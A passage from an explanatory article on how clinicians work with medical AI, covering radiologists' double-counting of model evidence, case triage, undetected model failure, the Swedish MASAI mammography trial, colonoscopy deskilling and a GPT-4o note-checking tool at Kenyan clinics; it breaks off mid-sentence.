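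Suppose that 20% of patients have pneumonia, so the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. On one patient's X-ray, a radiologist sees a haze that is four times as common in people with pneumonia as in people without it. The patient has neither fever nor cough, which is half as common in people with pneumonia. The model detects the same haze. It also detects a faint texture that the radiologist can't see, and that is again half as common in people with pneumonia. If the three clues are otherwise unrelated, the odds are:

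$$\text{Radiologist: } 0.25 \times 4 \times 0.5 = 0.5 \quad (33\%)$$

$$\text{Model: } 0.25 \times 4 \times 0.5 = 0.5 \quad (33\%)$$

$$\text{All three clues, each once: } 0.25 \times 4 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25 \quad (20\%)$$

$$\text{Haze counted twice: } 0.25 \times 4 \times 0.5 \times (4 \times 0.5) = 1 \quad (50\%)$$

The model's 33% looks like support for pneumonia because it is above the usual 20%. But the radiologist already knew about the haze, and all the model adds is the texture, which is evidence against pneumonia. The right response to the model's 33% is to go down from 33% to 20%. A radiologist who treats it as a fresh opinion goes up to 50%. With the weights from the experiment, the results are:

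| How the radiologist combines the two estimates | Probability of pneumonia |
|---|---|
| Ignores the model | 33% |
| Correctly | 20% |
| Gives the model too little weight ($b = 0.26$, $d = 1$), but counts the haze once | 29% |
| Counts the haze twice, with full weights | 50% |
| Makes both errors ($b = 0.26$, $d = 0.88$) | 39% |

This can change whether the patient gets follow-up. The radiologists' choices implied that they typically considered a missed finding twice as bad as a false alarm. Follow-up is then worthwhile when the probability $p$ of a finding satisfies $2p > 1 - p$, which means $p$ is above 33%. The radiologist in the example was exactly undecided without the model. A radiologist who reasoned correctly would not order follow-up, but one who made both errors would.

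The real radiologists behaved much like this. When the model's probability was between 20% and 60%, they raised their estimates on average, although a perfect reasoner would have lowered them. The team also sorted the readings by what the theory predicted:

| Predicted response to the model | Share of readings | Change in error |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too far | 25% | −0.095 |
| Right direction, perhaps too far | 52% | +0.032 |
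| Wrong direction | 22% | +0.042 |

The three changes almost cancel out when weighted by their shares. Fear of being sued might also make radiologists raise their estimates, but it wouldn't explain why they lowered them when the model was confident that a finding was absent.

Rudin argued that clinicians can't add their own information to a score unless they know what is already in it, as with the haze. Apart from any effect on trust, an explanation could help by showing the radiologist which evidence the model has already used. A heatmap would do this only partly, since colour over the haze would show that the model had used the same area as the radiologist, but not whether it had relied on the texture or how much the haze counted. Agarwal and colleagues did not test explanations.

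With the model, 48% of the radiologists improved. Neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted which radiologists improved. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) found larger gains among radiologists who judged their own accuracy well.

### When a radiologist and a model can beat both

Complementarity depends on what happens when the two disagree. Suppose that a radiologist and a model each give a yes-or-no answer on 1,000 X-rays:

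| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist right | 680 | 70 |
| Radiologist wrong | 170 | 80 |

Alone, the radiologist is right about 750 X-rays and the model about 850. They disagree about 240. If the radiologist keeps every answer on which they agree, and picks the right side in a share $r$ of the disagreements, the number of correct answers is $680 + 240r$. This is more than 850 only if $r$ is above 170/240, or 71%. In general, if the radiologist alone is right in $h$ cases and the model alone in $m$, the two together beat both when

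$$r > \frac{\max(h, m)}{h + m}$$

So the radiologist and the model must each be right about some cases that the other gets wrong, and somebody must be fairly good at telling which cases those are. A radiologist who settled every disagreement by tossing a coin would get 800 right. That would satisfy Friedman's theorem, because it is more than the radiologist would get right alone, but the hospital would do better to use the model alone.

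The formula also shows why it matters which partner is more accurate. A radiologist who always keeps the first answer has $r = 70/240$, or 29%, and has to improve a great deal to reach 71%. If the radiologist were the more accurate one, with the 70 and the 170 reversed, always keeping the first answer would give 71%, and any sensible use of the model would improve on that.

This fits the results of *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 in medicine and many other fields. On average, people and AI together did significantly worse than whichever was better alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Combinations tended to do better than either alone where people outperformed the AI, and worse than the AI alone where the AI outperformed people.

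*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* points out that few of these experiments gave people a chance to learn. It re-analysed the same studies and found tentative evidence of better results when participants were told whether their answers were right. Explanations were associated with complementarity when people had this feedback, and with the opposite when they didn't. Other differences between the experiments may be responsible. But the finding suggests one reason why explanations have had disappointing results among clinicians, who received no feedback in any of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed.

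### Sending each case to the radiologist or the model

A hospital can also get complementarity without asking anyone to combine two opinions. It can let the model decide the cases on which it is confident and send the rest to a radiologist. Suppose the same 1,000 X-rays divide up like this, with a radiologist who, as in the experiment, gains nothing on average from seeing the model's probability:

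| Model's probability of disease | X-rays | Model right | Radiologist right | Radiologist with model right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 600 | 570 | 460 | 475 |
| 10 to 90% | 300 | 189 | 210 | 195 |
| Over 90% | 100 | 91 | 80 | 80 |
| All | 1,000 | 850 | 750 | 750 |

If the model decides the first and third groups and the radiologist reads the second without seeing the model's probability, together they get 570 + 210 + 91 = 871 right. That is more than either gets right alone, and the radiologist reads only 300 X-rays.

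Whether those readings are worth paying for depends on the cost of a mistake. Let $A_R(s)$ and $A_M(s)$ be the accuracy of the radiologist and the model on cases where the model's probability is $s$. If a mistake costs $c$ and a reading costs $C$, the hospital should send a case to the radiologist when

$$c\,\big(A_R(s) - A_M(s)\big) > C$$

In the middle group, the radiologist is right 70% of the time and the model 63%. At \$10 a reading, roughly what Agarwal and colleagues paid, the radiologist is worth using if a mistake costs more than 10/0.07, or about \$143.

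Agarwal and colleagues worked out the best such rule from their own data, adding the option of a radiologist who sees the model's probability. For cloudy areas in the lungs, the model should decide almost every case if a missed finding costs less than \$100. As the cost rises, radiologists should decide more cases, up to about 51%, mostly without seeing the model's probability. The rule with the fewest costly mistakes would also save about \$4.90 a patient in reading time compared with having radiologists read every case unaided. If radiologists reasoned perfectly, they should see the model's probability in most cases once mistakes were expensive. Even at \$10,000 a mistake, though, the model could decide 21% of cases alone, because the radiologists would only have agreed with it.

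The experiment therefore counts against the usual arrangement, in which a radiologist reads every image with the model's output alongside. It doesn't count against using radiologists. (Breast screening in Sweden uses a related form of triage, discussed later.)

The rule depends on the model's confidence being justified. The chest X-ray models that used shortcuts could be confidently wrong at a new hospital, and under this rule nobody would look at those images. To detect such errors, a hospital would have to keep sending radiologists a random sample of confident cases. The analysis also treats one finding at a time, but a real X-ray may show several, and a radiologist who has to look for any of them will see the whole image.

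Agarwal and colleagues also point out that a system that sends radiologists only the doubtful X-rays can change what they expect of each case. They cite 2025 work on designing human-AI collaboration by Agarwal, Moehring and the economist Alexander Wolitzky. Radiologists who know that an X-ray was sent because it was doubtful may read it differently than they would in a mixed pile like those in the experiment.

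### Doctors whose model slowly failed

Radiologists in this experiment gave a good model too little weight. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, studied what happens when a good model starts to fail. They asked 48 participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They call all the participants physicians, though 18 were final-year medical students. They first told participants that an AI had been 96% accurate in tests. But they had set its advice by hand, making it right in 90% of the first ten cases, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last ten cases, the picture of the sound waves also came from a different recording than the sound, as a further sign of a malfunction.

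Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. About 42% of their answers in the last block were wrong, and in all of these they had agreed with the AI. Afterwards, 12.5% mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable, and 37.5% did so when the researchers asked about changes.

The same people under-relied on the AI at the start. In the first block it was right nine times out of ten, and they would have done better by copying it. Both errors could come from giving advice a roughly constant weight, which would be too small when the AI was right 90% of the time and far too large when it was always wrong.

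Schlicker and colleagues suggest two standards for successful human oversight. The person and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the person alone. Participants failed the first standard in the first block and the second in the other three.

The failure was hard for the doctors to notice. Suppose a doctor is right three times out of four without help, and the AI's mistakes are unrelated to the doctor's. On average, they will disagree on 3 of the first 10 cases, then on 4.5, 5 and 7.5 of each subsequent 10. A rise to 7.5 ought to alarm anyone, but the step from 3 to 4.5 could easily be chance, and a doctor who has just heard that the AI is 96% accurate may blame it on a run of hard cases. A hospital that pooled disagreements over thousands of patients would see the change at once. Schlicker and colleagues likewise suggest that hospitals and developers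 are better placed than doctors to detect malfunctions. Their experiment compressed a failure into 40 cases, without patients to examine or any other information, and a slower decline would probably be even harder to notice.

### Recording one's own judgement first

A common proposal for preventing over-reliance is to have doctors commit to an answer before they see the model's. According to Bihorac (2026), in *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis*, W. Michael Brode recommends this in a 2026 review and wants developers to build the step into their software. The idea is that doctors who have already thought about the case will use the model's advice to correct their own judgement instead of starting from the advice.

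Schlicker and colleagues tested this by making half of their participants classify each sound before the AI's advice appeared. It didn't help. In the last block, those who judged first were right 52% of the time and the others 65%. On the published averages and spreads, that gap could be due to chance, but it gives no sign of a benefit. (With language models, Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, also compared the two orders, and Bihorac reports no significant difference in reasoning scores.)

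The accuracy of participants' first answers, given before they saw the AI's advice, did not fall significantly from block to block, so neither harder cases nor the mismatched picture is likely to explain the decline. Their confidence in those answers did fall, and faster than their trust in the AI. After a system with a reputation for 96% accuracy had contradicted them enough times, they seem to have doubted themselves first, so a doctor can form an independent opinion and still give it up.

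Recording a doctor's judgement before showing them the model's could be more useful if the doctor didn't then have to combine the two. In the radiology experiment, the formula with an AUC of 0.88 combined the model's probabilities with estimates that radiologists had given without the model. It could account correctly for evidence the two shared, which the radiologists could not. Agarwal and colleagues warn that people might respond strategically to such a system. For example, a radiologist who expects the software to lower an estimate of 70% might enter 95%. But even without the formula, the hospital could use the recorded answers to see how often doctor and model disagree and, later, which was right.

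### Learning from what happens to patients

Feedback might teach doctors when to trust a model, but it isn't always enough. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, report two online experiments with 223 physicians. Each physician saw 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease, decided whether to give each one a new drug, and learned immediately whether the patient had recovered. An AI had labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to the drug and half less sensitive. The labels meant nothing. In the first experiment the drug worked equally well for everyone, and in the second it didn't work at all. At the end, the physicians rated its effectiveness from 0 to 100:

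| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovered without it | 20% | 70% |
| Gave it to "highly sensitive" patients | 89% | 78% |
| Gave it to "less sensitive" patients | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "less sensitive" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both | 50 | 0 |

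Following the labels also limited what the physicians could learn. In the first experiment they treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, leaving only 3 untreated for comparison. The two treated groups were also so small that their recovery rates could differ by about 14 percentage points by chance, so one physician could not have firmly disproved the labels. Someone who assumed that the AI had been tested would reasonably keep some trust in it, and Vinas and colleagues accept that some of the deference may have been sensible.

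This defence is much weaker for the second experiment. The average physician there treated about 11 "less sensitive" patients, of whom about 8 recovered, and left 19 untreated, of whom about 13 recovered. The drug plainly did little or nothing, yet physicians rated it at 47. Part of this error would have occurred without any AI, because people tend to credit a treatment when most patients recover anyway. The labels caused the rest, which is the difference between the two groups of patients. It is not yet known whether physicians would make the same error with a disease they knew and a patient's full history.

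In ordinary practice, radiologists' reliance on a model can change a great deal over time. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced a program that detects blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the cases it flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. Some still rejected half, while others accepted nearly all. They may have learned how good the program was, or they may have stopped checking it carefully. Patient mortality did not change, which makes serious harm less likely, but mortality is too crude a measure of whether each scan was read correctly to settle the question.

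A trial that compares doctors with and without a model over a few weeks can miss changes in how they behave as they get used to it. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance had dealt with changes in behaviour over repeated use. They divide a tool's total effect into the effect of first use and the effect of getting used to it. If a tool raises accuracy by 3 points on first use but makes users careless enough to lose 4 later, it lowers accuracy overall, although a short trial would favour it. To separate the two effects, they propose giving the tool to some clinicians from the start, never giving it to others, and introducing or withdrawing it at random times for the rest. Withdrawal would also show whether relying on the tool had made clinicians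 worse at working without it.

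## AI-supported breast cancer screening in Sweden

Agarwal and colleagues used past X-rays to work out how to divide cases between a model and radiologists. Researchers in southern Sweden tested a more cautious division on real patients in the MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). At least one radiologist read every mammogram, and a model's score determined which ones a second radiologist also read.

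### Double reading and interval cancers

Sweden invites women aged 40 to 74 for a mammogram every 18 months to two years. Radiologists find cancer in about 5 of every 1,000 women. Because the signs can be faint, European guidelines recommend double reading, in which two radiologists assess every mammogram. In difficult cases, two radiologists decide in a consensus meeting whether to recall the woman for more tests. The trial's first report, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023), cites an estimate that double reading finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or one extra cancer for about every 2,300 extra readings. Many countries are short of breast radiologists.

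Two readers still miss some cancers. An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening is due. Some can't be seen on the earlier mammogram, but in retrospective studies about 20 to 30% showed highly suspicious signs there. Interval cancers generally have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening. Screening programmes count them because a woman with a normal result doesn't get a biopsy, so a missed cancer becomes known only when it causes symptoms or appears on a later mammogram.

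### How the model divided the mammograms

For half of the women, a deep learning program called Transpara gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. For scores from 8 to 10, the program also marked suspicious areas. Radiologists could see the score from the start but were told to turn on the marks only after reading the images. The program flagged roughly the top 1% as extra high risk, and radiologists were supposed to recall these women unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

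The other half of the women had standard double reading without AI. The same 16 radiologists read for both groups, and each rolled a die before a session to decide which group to read for.

Lång and colleagues show how well the score sorted the first 39,996 women in the AI group:

| Score | Readers | Women | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
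| 8 to 9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 72.3 |

(The program failed to score the remaining 306.) The 7% of women with a score of 10 had 85% of the detected cancers. However, the table leaves out cancers the radiologists missed. In earlier studies of the same version of the program, only 45% of interval cancers had a score of 10, so under the trial's rules just one radiologist would have read most of those women's mammograms. The trial therefore had to check whether interval cancers increased.

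### Where the saving comes from

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, report that the AI group needed 44.2% fewer readings. If each consensus meeting counts as two readings, the totals can be rebuilt almost exactly:

| Readings | AI group (53,043 women) | Standard group (52,872 women) |
|---|---|---|
| First reading | 53,043 | 52,872 |
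| Second reading, score 10 | 3,800 | – |
| Second reading, no score available | 368 | – |
| Second reading, everyone | – | 52,872 |
| Consensus meetings | 4,046 | 3,916 |
| Total | 61,257 | 109,660 |

Radiologists made 61,248 screen readings in the AI-supported group and 109,692 in the standard screening group. The whole reduction comes from the roughly 48,900 women with scores from 1 to 9 who had no second reader. The researchers had worried that radiologists reading alone would refer many more cases to consensus meetings, but the rate hardly changed (3.8% against 3.7%). Dropping second readings altogether would have saved only about 4,200 more readings, so keeping them for the women most likely to have cancer adds little work.

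Nobody measured the time saved, but at the 50 readings an hour that Lång and colleagues assume, the difference in readings amounts to about 970 hours of a radiologist's work. The true saving may be smaller if mammograms with marks took longer to read.

### More cancers found at screening

Radiologists found 338 cancers in the AI group (6.4 per 1,000 women) and 262 in the standard group (5.0 per 1,000). The rate was 29% higher in the AI group (95% confidence interval 9 to 51%). Radiologists recalled 83 more women in that group, but only seven more had false alarms.

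Finding more cancers doesn't always help patients, because some grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. Detecting these cancers is called overdiagnosis, and it can lead to unnecessary treatment. Of the 76 extra cancers, 23 were in situ, meaning they hadn't invaded the surrounding tissue. Reassuringly, none of the extra in situ cancers of the most common type were low-grade. But among invasive cancers, the largest increase was in grade I, the least aggressive grade (100 with AI support, 67 without).

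The final results appeared in January 2026. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report on the 105,934 women whom the trial randomized, less 19 exclusions. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group, which is 82 cancers against 93. Counting interval cancers as the ones that screening missed gives the sensitivity:

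$$\text{AI: } \frac{338}{338 + 82} = 80.5\% \qquad \text{Standard: } \frac{262}{262 + 93} = 73.8\%$$

The difference in sensitivity is statistically significant (p = 0.031), and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Most of the gain in sensitivity comes from the extra cancers found at screening. If the AI group had had as many interval cancers as the other group (93), its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%.

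Because the trial assigned women at random, about the same number in each group should have had cancer. Doctors knew of 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the standard group. Many of the 65 cancers that make up the difference were probably present in the standard group but still undiagnosed. Some would have been found at a later screening, perhaps when they were harder to treat, and others might never have caused harm. The trial can't show how many there were of each. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, points out that the trial's analyses did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

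### What a non-inferior result permits one to say

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports "12 per cent fewer interval cancers". That matches the count in the trial, but it doesn't establish that AI-supported screening prevents interval cancers.

The main purpose of the trial was to find out whether using one reader for most women would let too many cancers through. The researchers decided in advance that they would accept at most 20% more interval cancers. The AI procedure would count as non-inferior if the whole confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates lay below 1.20. The interval can be calculated from the counts:

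$$\exp\left(\ln 0.88 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{1}{82} + \frac{1}{93}}\right) = 0.65 \text{ to } 1.18$$

The upper end of the interval is just below 1.20, so the procedure passed. But the interval includes 1, the value for no difference, and the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. In absolute terms, The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives a reduction of 0.21 per 1,000 women, with an interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more.

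AI-supported screening probably doesn't raise the rate of interval cancers by a fifth or more. The best single estimate is a small reduction, of 12%, but AI-supported screening has not been shown to reduce the rate. To rule out "no difference" with that estimate, the trial would have needed about five times as many interval cancers, and so more than half a million women.

The 20% margin is a judgement about how much risk the reduced workload is worth. In a group of this size, it allows about 19 more interval cancers. With a 15% margin, the same result would be inconclusive. But the higher detection rate makes an increase of that size less plausible, because finding more cancers at screening should leave fewer to appear afterwards.

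Lund University also reports 27% fewer interval cancers of aggressive subtypes, 43 against 59. The same formula gives an interval of 0.49 to 1.08 for this ratio, so chance could explain that difference too. Gommers and colleagues report the difference only descriptively.

### Germany's larger study without randomization

Germany's PRAIM study points in the same direction and is more than four times as large, but its evidence is weaker. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) studied 461,818 women at 12 screening sites. Two radiologists read every mammogram, and each could choose to use software from the company Vara. The software tagged more than half of the mammograms as normal before anyone read them. It also had a "safety net" for the 1.5% it rated most suspicious. The radiologist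 first read these without help, and if they saw nothing suspicious, the software showed an alert and marked the suspicious area.

Radiologists saw this alert for 2,233 mammograms. They changed their assessment of 1,077, recalled 541 women and found 204 cancers. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, although the second radiologist might have caught some of them. It isn't yet known how many of the women whose alerts were rejected had cancer.

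The radiologists also chose which mammograms to read with the software, and they could see the "normal" tag before choosing. Some read the normal-tagged mammograms in Vara's viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because Vara's viewer at first lacked a convenient zoom. This put too many easy cases in the AI group. The researchers corrected for it by giving more weight to mammograms that were about equally likely to end up in either group, given the tag and the pair of radiologists. The correction made a large difference:

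| Per 1,000 women | AI, raw | No AI, raw | AI, corrected | No AI, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled | 44.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |

After correction, the gain in detection was 17.6% (confidence interval 5.7 to 30.8%), more than twice the raw gain, and the recall rate was slightly lower instead of clearly higher. The correction is reasonable, and a check with an imaginary treatment found no false effect. But the result depends on the assumption that the researchers identified every important influence on the radiologists' choice, which MASAI didn't need. The study's affiliations also include Vara. More than half of the extra cancers in PRAIM were in situ, compared with less than a third in MASAI, so overdiagnosis is a greater concern in PRAIM.

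The way radiologists use a program may matter as much as the program itself. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, compares MASAI with ScreenTrustCAD, where replacing one of the two radiologists with AI raised cancer detection by about 4%. In Korea, where one radiologist reads each mammogram, AI support raised detection by 13.8%. The review advises against averaging these results because the studies addressed different questions.

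MASAI took place at one reading centre with one make of mammography machine, so its thresholds may not suit other programmes. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that researchers running Google's mammography program at 12 British sites had to recalibrate its threshold for the new data.

### A score and a location, but no reasons

The AI showed the Swedish radiologists how suspicious a mammogram was and where to look, but not why it was suspicious. Like pathologists using Paige Prostate, they could examine the marked spot themselves.

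The radiologists used their own judgement rather than simply following the program. They had instructions to recall nearly all women in the extra-high-risk category, but they recalled only 38.9% of them. In the trial's first report, 136 of the 189 women they recalled from this category had cancer. Only follow-up of the women they didn't recall could show how often they were wrong to dismiss a warning.

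Lång and colleagues wanted the score to bias radiologists, an effect that developers often try to prevent. They expected radiologists who knew the score to recall women at high risk more readily and women at low risk less readily. Suppose that a faint shadow is 20 times as common in women with cancer as in women without it. At the rates in the table of scores, a woman with this shadow would have a 61% chance of cancer if her score were 10, but only a 0.4% chance if her score were from 1 to 7.

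This calculation is too simple, because the program has probably already used the shadow in its score. Agarwal's radiologists made the same mistake of counting evidence twice. The good overall results suggest that the bias did more good than harm in Malmö. But no group of radiologists saw the marks without the scores, so the trial can't show what each contributed. A wrong low score could still do harm. Sánchez describes smaller experiments in which readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI gave wrong advice or missed a cancer.

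Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists, like the TREWS users, came to trust the program by learning what happened to their patients, in this case the women they recalled. The gain in detection was 20% among the first 80,000 women and 29% in the whole trial. This increase fits their idea but could easily be chance.

The MASAI trial is strong evidence that clinicians can benefit from a model without knowing the reasons for its outputs. It can't show whether giving reasons would have helped more, since nobody received them. The lack of reasons hasn't prevented adoption. According to Lund University, many Swedish regions have already begun to introduce AI-supported screening.

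### Whether readers lose their skill

A radiologist who always works with AI may become worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that introduced an AI program to point out such growths. The study compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without the program in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 colonoscopies before and 22.4% of the 648 after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

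The program may not have caused the drop. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani notes that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. Osmani also doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months. Zhou adds that the study didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, and that it is unclear whether the later patients examined without AI were chosen at random.

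The patients also differed, but one difference should have raised detection, because the later group had more men, who are more likely to have adenomas. After adjustment for several such factors, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. The researchers told The Hospitalist that a decline in several centres and among most of the doctors pointed to "a genuine change in behavior". That could mean the doctors changed their habits, such as by searching less actively while expecting a program to help, without any lasting loss of skill. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy didn't change.

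A later Norwegian trial found no clear loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
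|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse after AI than before it. As with the interval cancers, this doesn't rule out a change. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors' odds ratio runs from 0.76 to 1.12, and the lower end would mean a fall from 28% to about 23%, not much smaller than the fall in Poland. These doctors also gained nothing from the program while they had it, so they may never have relied on it.

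The studies also differed in that the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when they worked without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once doctors stop using the program. They also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline, though the doctors may have improved with experience during that time.

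Any decline in skill could distort trials as well as harm patients. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that AI may look better in colonoscopy trials partly because doctors who have used it do worse without it in the comparison group. The same could have happened in MASAI, whose radiologists switched between reading with and without AI. But they found 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women in the standard group, about the same as the screening programme's rate before the trial, so a large loss of skill is unlikely.

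Radiologists in the trial, however, kept practising without AI, and they might not if a programme adopted it for everyone. They would still be the only human check on low-scoring mammograms, where they found one cancer in about 5,000 readings. Many of the trial's radiologists read about that many mammograms in a year, so they would get very little practice at catching the AI's mistakes. A screening programme could run some randomly chosen sessions without AI, as was done in Malmö by rolling a die, to keep radiologists in practice and measure whether their unaided reading was getting worse.

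## A language model checking clinicians' notes in Kenya

The Swedish radiologists saw a score and a marked spot, but no reasons. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can give reasons in ordinary sentences. They can also read the free-text notes where clinicians record much of what they learn about a patient. Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, uses a language model to check these notes while the patient is still in the clinic.

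### How AI Consult works

Penda's patients usually see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree and treats people of all ages, often without a senior colleague to ask. The officer types the patient's details into an electronic record. Each time the officer moves on from one of five fields (the main complaint, the clinical notes, the tests, the diagnosis or the medicines), a program called AI Consult sends the entries so far to GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI.

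*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model returns a colour, a reason for it and an action to consider, in under three seconds on average. Green appears as a tick. Yellow, for moderate concerns, appears as a bell that the officer can open or ignore. Red, for serious risks, opens a pop-up that the officer has to acknowledge before going on. The officer can then change the plan or leave it unchanged.

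Penda wrote instructions that go to the model with every set of notes, rather than training it on Penda's own patients. The instructions include a summary of Kenyan guidelines and examples of what deserves each colour. Clinical staff could correct the program by rewriting these instructions. In early tests, the program gave red alerts for so many missing details of patients' histories that officers would have had to change how they wrote notes, so Penda made that rule more lenient but kept the red alert for missing vital signs.

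NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. The clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, thought he had a cold. A yellow alert flagged his high heart rate and prompted her to check his heart. She heard a whoosh through the stethoscope, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. The heart rate was in the notes, but the model couldn't detect the whoosh because it works only with what the officer has typed. Its data therefore lacks anything the officer didn't ask about, notice or write down.

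### Fewer errors in the notes

From January to April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of its officers. Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits with and without it. They had 108 physicians rate the notes from 5,666 of these visits without knowing which officers had the tool. These were the results after a first month of getting used to it:

| Type of error | Relative reduction with AI Consult | Visits needed to avoid one error |
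|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 32% | 11 |
| Choosing tests | 10% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% | 14 |

The last row implies that the share of visits with a treatment error fell from about 57% to 49%.

In the first month the tool had much less effect on treatment (a 4% reduction, which could be chance), because officers often left red alerts unresolved. Penda's managers found that most of these alerts were sound, and started coaching officers and showing each one how often they left alerts in red compared with their colleagues. The share of visits that ended in red then fell from 35–40% to 20%. In the comparison group, where the program ran without showing its output, the share stayed at about 40%. The alerts had included written reasons from the beginning, but these alone had not persuaded the officers to act.

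Officers also seem to have learned from the tool. The share of visits in which the first check marked at least one field red fell from 45% to 35%, so officers were avoiding some mistakes before any alert appeared.

The study measured the quality of notes, which is easier to improve than the quality of care. An officer who already told patients when to come back, but started writing it down because of an alert, would get a better rating for the same care. The raters agreed only modestly about what counted as an error. When Korom and colleagues had another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, rate the notes, the reduction in treatment errors was larger, at 22%, possibly because officers had partly learned to write what such models rate highly. OpenAI funded the study, and several of its employees took part. In follow-up calls eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't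 feeling better, against 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### The randomized trial

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, report a larger test of how patients fared. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a hospital or emergency department, or suffered harm or an error such as a missed diagnosis. Six Kenyan family physicians judged the possible failures without knowing which group each patient was in.

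Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI Consult (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). The odds of failure were about 8% higher with the tool, but 23% lower after adjustment for the clinic and the officer (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

The two results can both be correct because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with AI Consult and 401 saw one without it. At the Pipeline clinic the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at the clinics where AI Consult had most of the patients, the tool will look worse than it is. Here is an invented example with two clinics:

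| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 75 of 2,500 (3.0%) | 60 of 1,500 (4.0%) | 0.74 |
| Clinic B | 12 of 1,500 (0.8%) | 25 of 2,500 (1.0%) | 0.80 |
| Both | 87 of 4,000 (2.2%) | 85 of 4,000 (2.1%) | 1.02 |

The AI group does better at each clinic but slightly worse overall, because most of its patients went to clinic A, where failure is common for everyone. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Agweyu and colleagues dealt with it by fitting a model of the form

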